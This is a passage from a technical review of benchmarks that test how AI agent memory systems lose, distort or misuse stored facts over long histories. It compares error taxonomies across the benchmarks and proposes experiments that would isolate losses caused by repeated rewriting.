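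4. Did the answering model use it correctly? If not, this is a reasoning error.

In one case, a character named Thorne builds clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The memory store recorded that he builds them and that he charts the weeks when his focus spikes. When asked whether Thorne would start one at 5 out of 10, the agent replied "Probably not", but added that he might do a small related task. The judge recorded a summary error because the store had lost the threshold. On 100 answers that people also graded, the judge chose the same type of error as they did 98.4% of the time.

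Garg and colleagues also tested a store that keeps every conversation word for word, which rules out storage and summary errors. It did best on the rules with conditions and worst on questions that needed several scattered facts, where it often failed to retrieve them all. On a given dataset, it often beat at least one other system but rarely beat all of them. Using a stronger model inside the memory systems usually didn't improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it.

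MemFail's entries average between 54 and 297 tokens, so a fact goes through few writes before the question is asked. The judge sees only the final store, so if a condition is missing, the label "summary error" could mean that either the first summary or a later edit dropped it.

### Asking about the same facts again

Of these benchmarks, AgingBench comes closest to testing accumulation. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) runs agents through 50 to 200 sessions and asks them the same factual questions at a series of checkpoints. The main experiments have ten checkpoints between session 8 and session 50. Answering a question does not change the memory, and a program scores every answer against a key.

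They divide the decline into four kinds and measure each separately.

| Kind of decline | What happens | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Writing and rewriting drop details | Share of planted facts missing from the memory at the last checkpoint |
| Interference | Similar entries crowd out the right one | Fall in accuracy, from the first checkpoint to the last, on facts still in the memory |
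| Revision | The agent uses a superseded value | Share of changed facts answered with another version |
| Maintenance | Replacing the model that writes the memory causes losses | Extra loss of stored facts compared with a run that keeps the same model |

For example, an agent that tracks budgets for several clients might lose one client's figure (compression), give another client's figure (interference) or give last month's (revision). The maintenance test replaces the model at session 30 and compares the run with a paired one that has the same history but no replacement, so ordinary losses from compression cancel out.

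These results cover six of the ten memory systems, with Claude Haiku 5.5 as the model. A negative number means that fewer facts disappeared after the replacement.

| Memory system | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over the raw conversations | 0% | 29% | 56% | 0% |
| Notes the model manages itself | 1% | 3% | 4% | 0% |
| Running summary | 60% | 24% | 35% | −5% |
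| Consolidating memory | 88% | 23% | 13% | −4% |
| SimpleMem | 0% | 4% | 6% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 24% | 27% | 22% | 3% |

No system was best on all four measures, as Zhu, Ro and colleagues stress, but the self-managed notes came close. The same design lost 76% of the facts with the much older GPT-4o mini, so the choice of model mattered a great deal. Newer models did not always lose fewer facts, however. The consolidating memory lost 88% of the facts with Haiku 5.5 and only 30% with the older Haiku 4.5. When another model took over from Haiku 4.5 at session 30, that memory ended with 64 percentage points fewer of its early facts than it kept in the paired run. A memory held to a tight size limit lost facts under every model.

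The four measures partly depend on one another. The consolidating memory's 13% for revision partly reflects its forgetting, because a changed fact that is missing from memory does not count as outdated. Its interference score is based on very little data, because an 88% loss leaves about 17 of the 144 planted facts (eight in each of 18 histories) at the last checkpoint.

The compression measure counts facts that never reached the memory together with facts that a later rewrite removed. The checkpoints distinguish the two, and Zhu, Ro and colleagues report that in systems that extract facts, such as Mem0, most losses occur at the first write. Systems that repeatedly rewrite their memory keep losing facts as the history grows. However, the program only checks whether the planted value occurs somewhere in the memory. If a rewrite changed Dana's deadline from 14 to 15 April, the check would record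 a missing fact instead of a changed one. If a rewrite attached the right date to another client's file, the check would record no loss.

These benchmarks find the step at fault by replacing parts of the system with perfect substitutes. Suppose an agent answers 55% of questions correctly, 70% with a perfect search of its own store, and 95% when given the original passages. Of its 45 points of error, 15 come from its search, 25 from what it wrote to the store, and 5 from misusing evidence.

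Another experiment suggests that testing a memory with direct questions overestimates how well it works. When the user made a request that depended on a fact without stating it, such as asking for an email to "my gym", accuracy fell across the systems tested. Most of the failed replies still looked complete, and only a minority asked the user for the missing detail.

The table gathers the answers for all six benchmarks.

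| Benchmark | Number of rewrites | Inspection of the stored text | How far it traces an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | Left to the system, not counted | None | Not at all |
| LongMemEval | Left to the system, not counted | None | Not at all |
| MemoryAgentBench | Depends on the system and the chunk size, not counted | None | Not at all |
| HaluMem | Left to the system, not counted | After each relevant session, for new and changed facts | To extraction, updating or answering |
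| MemFail | Few, not varied | Once, when the question arrives | To summarising, storing, retrieving or reasoning |
| AgingBench | Left to the system over 50 to 200 sessions, not varied separately | At each checkpoint, for planted values | To writing, search or use, and to the interval between two checkpoints |

### When the stored text is not at fault

AgingBench's first row of results shows that a retrieval failure can easily look like distortion. The system kept the raw conversations, and the facts in question never changed, yet accuracy on them fell by 29 points with Haiku 5.5 and 37 with GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini rarely abstained and increasingly gave another person's value. The correct entry was intact but the search had failed to return it, so a user would wrongly think that the memory had mixed up two people.

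A model can use outdated or incomplete facts even when retrieval is perfect. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* reports a test in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash received all the evidence for 306 LongMemEval questions directly, without a memory system, and failed 36 of them. Judges from two model families agreed that 16 of the 36 failures (44.4%) came from using an outdated or incomplete version of the facts provided. That figure is probably an overestimate, since human annotators found this kind of error less often than the judges did, and with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. Another nine failures were correct answers in the wrong format.

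The same paper introduces StateMemBench, a harder test built around tempting wrong answers, such as a total that nobody recalculated after one of its inputs changed. With the whole conversation in context, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 14.9% of the 322 questions correctly and gave the tempting answer to 64.0%. The conversations were at most about 15,000 tokens long, and nothing had rewritten them. Even on LoCoMo, the model scored 58.7% with the full conversation, so its 46.2% with Mem0 does not mean Mem0 lost more than half of the facts.

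An old statement can make a model's answers worse just by being in the prompt. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 74 questions from FactConsolidation that have both an old and a new answer. In one condition, the model read the new statement and three unrelated ones. In the comparison condition, the old statement replaced one of the unrelated ones, so the amount of text stayed about the same. The prompt explained that statements with higher numbers replace earlier ones.

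| Model | New statement and three unrelated ones | New and old statements and two unrelated ones |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 87.8% |

In all 50 additional errors, the model gave the old answer. This matters for stores that only add records, because when a store keeps both New York and San Francisco, the model has to choose between them.

The experiment does not show that age alone led models to choose the old statements, because in many of these questions the old answer is also what the model learned in training. For instance, the list first gives Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and later names Thomas Kyd. A model that answers "Beaumarchais" may be relying on its general knowledge instead of the list. Poikarayil and colleagues suggest reversing the order or using unfamiliar names to separate the two explanations. They also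 found scoring mistakes in both directions. The benchmark's program rejected "goalie" because the answer key had "goaltender", and it accepted the outdated answer "rugby union" because it contains the correct answer, "rugby".

A memory benchmark therefore needs a baseline in which the same model answers with the evidence in its context, as in the no-rewriting arm of the chain tests.

### Different names for the same error

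Benchmarks that classify errors do not always count the same errors. *Conversational Hallucination Drift* (Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya) divides wrong answers on LongMemEval into commission, omission, distortion and confabulation. Three people labelled all 500 questions and agreed closely (kappa = 0.91). HaluMem uses similar categories (fabricated, wrong, conflicting and missing information), but it records errors in the memory store as well as in answers. The two schemes differ most on omission and confabulation.

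Suppose the store has lost the instruction to leave contractors out of Dana's payroll file. If the agent replies that it has no record of who should be in the file, both schemes record an omission. If it confidently replies that the contractors belong in the file, HaluMem records an omission in the store and a hallucination in the answer. Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya would not record an omission in this second case, because they use that term only when the model honestly signals that it found nothing.

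Suppose the store has the right deadline, 14 April, and the agent reads it but answers "15 April". In their scheme this can be a confabulation, since they found such errors even when the correct answer was in the context. In HaluMem it would count as an error in the answering step, not in the store. A developer who took "confabulation" to mean a fault in the memory would try to fix text that was already correct.

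Thorne's missing threshold shows the same difficulty with partial losses. MemFail calls it a summary error. HaluMem would probably count the fact as partly extracted and give it half credit. AgingBench's program would not find the number and would record the whole fact as missing. All three classifications are reasonable, but the benchmarks' error rates can't be meaningfully added or compared.

The word "drift" is similarly confusing. Both *Conversational Hallucination Drift* and *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* use it for wrong answers, even when the text the model read was correct. Neither measures how a stored claim changes from one round to the next.

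### Changes that would measure accumulation

Existing benchmarks already have long histories and checked answers, so they would need only modest changes.

The easiest way to find out when a stored claim changed is to save the whole store after every write. MemFail already requires each system to have a function that returns all its entries, and a tester could call it after each session instead of only when a question arrives. When an answer turns out to be wrong, the tester can run a binary search over the saved versions, which finds the change among 50 versions in about six checks. This works only if the claim stays wrong once it has gone wrong, which the tester can confirm on a sample.

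The next change is to repeat the questions. On LongMemEval, a tester could ask each question right after the last session that contains evidence for its answer, then again after 10, 20 and 40 unrelated sessions. These sessions should not conflict with the evidence, so that most correct answers stay the same. Questions that depend on the current date, such as how many months have passed since a museum visit, need a fixed date or should be left out. The agent should answer from a copy of its memory that the tester then discards. Otherwise the agent would store the question and answer, which would refresh its memory of the fact being tested.

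Repeated questions alone cannot isolate the effect of rewriting, because later sessions also add more text and more similar entries. Isolating it requires varying the number of rewrites while keeping the history fixed, for example by updating the memory less often. Zhang and colleagues did this with batches of puzzles in ARC-AGI Stream, and the COMPACT-Bench pilot varied how often a model compacted the same document. But a model that updates less often also has to handle more text at each update.

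Adding extra rewrites to a fixed history separates the effect of rewriting from the effects of search and new information. For example, a system might rewrite its memory after each of 48 sessions. In the first arm, the model does only those 48 rewrites. In the second, it does one extra rewrite after each session, with no new text to read, for 96 in total. In the third, it does four extra rewrites each time, for 240. The sessions, model, rewriting prompt and length limit are the same in every arm. If 80% of the claims are intact at the end of the first arm, 74% in the second and 61% in the third, the additional losses come from the extra rewriting, because search and new information affect the stored claims equally in all three.

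AgingBench needs the least adaptation. It already repeats its questions and inspects the memory at each checkpoint, and its settings control the length of the history, the number of similar facts and the number of times a fact changes. It would still need a setting for the number of rewrites per session and a check of whole claims instead of single values. AMemGym, another 2026 benchmark, could be adapted in a similar way. According to Zhu, Ro and colleagues, it repeats its questions after each of 11 to 21 periods of conversation and asks the assistant what it should have stored about the user. A tester would still need to read the stored memory directly, because an assistant's account of its own memory can contain the same errors as its answers.
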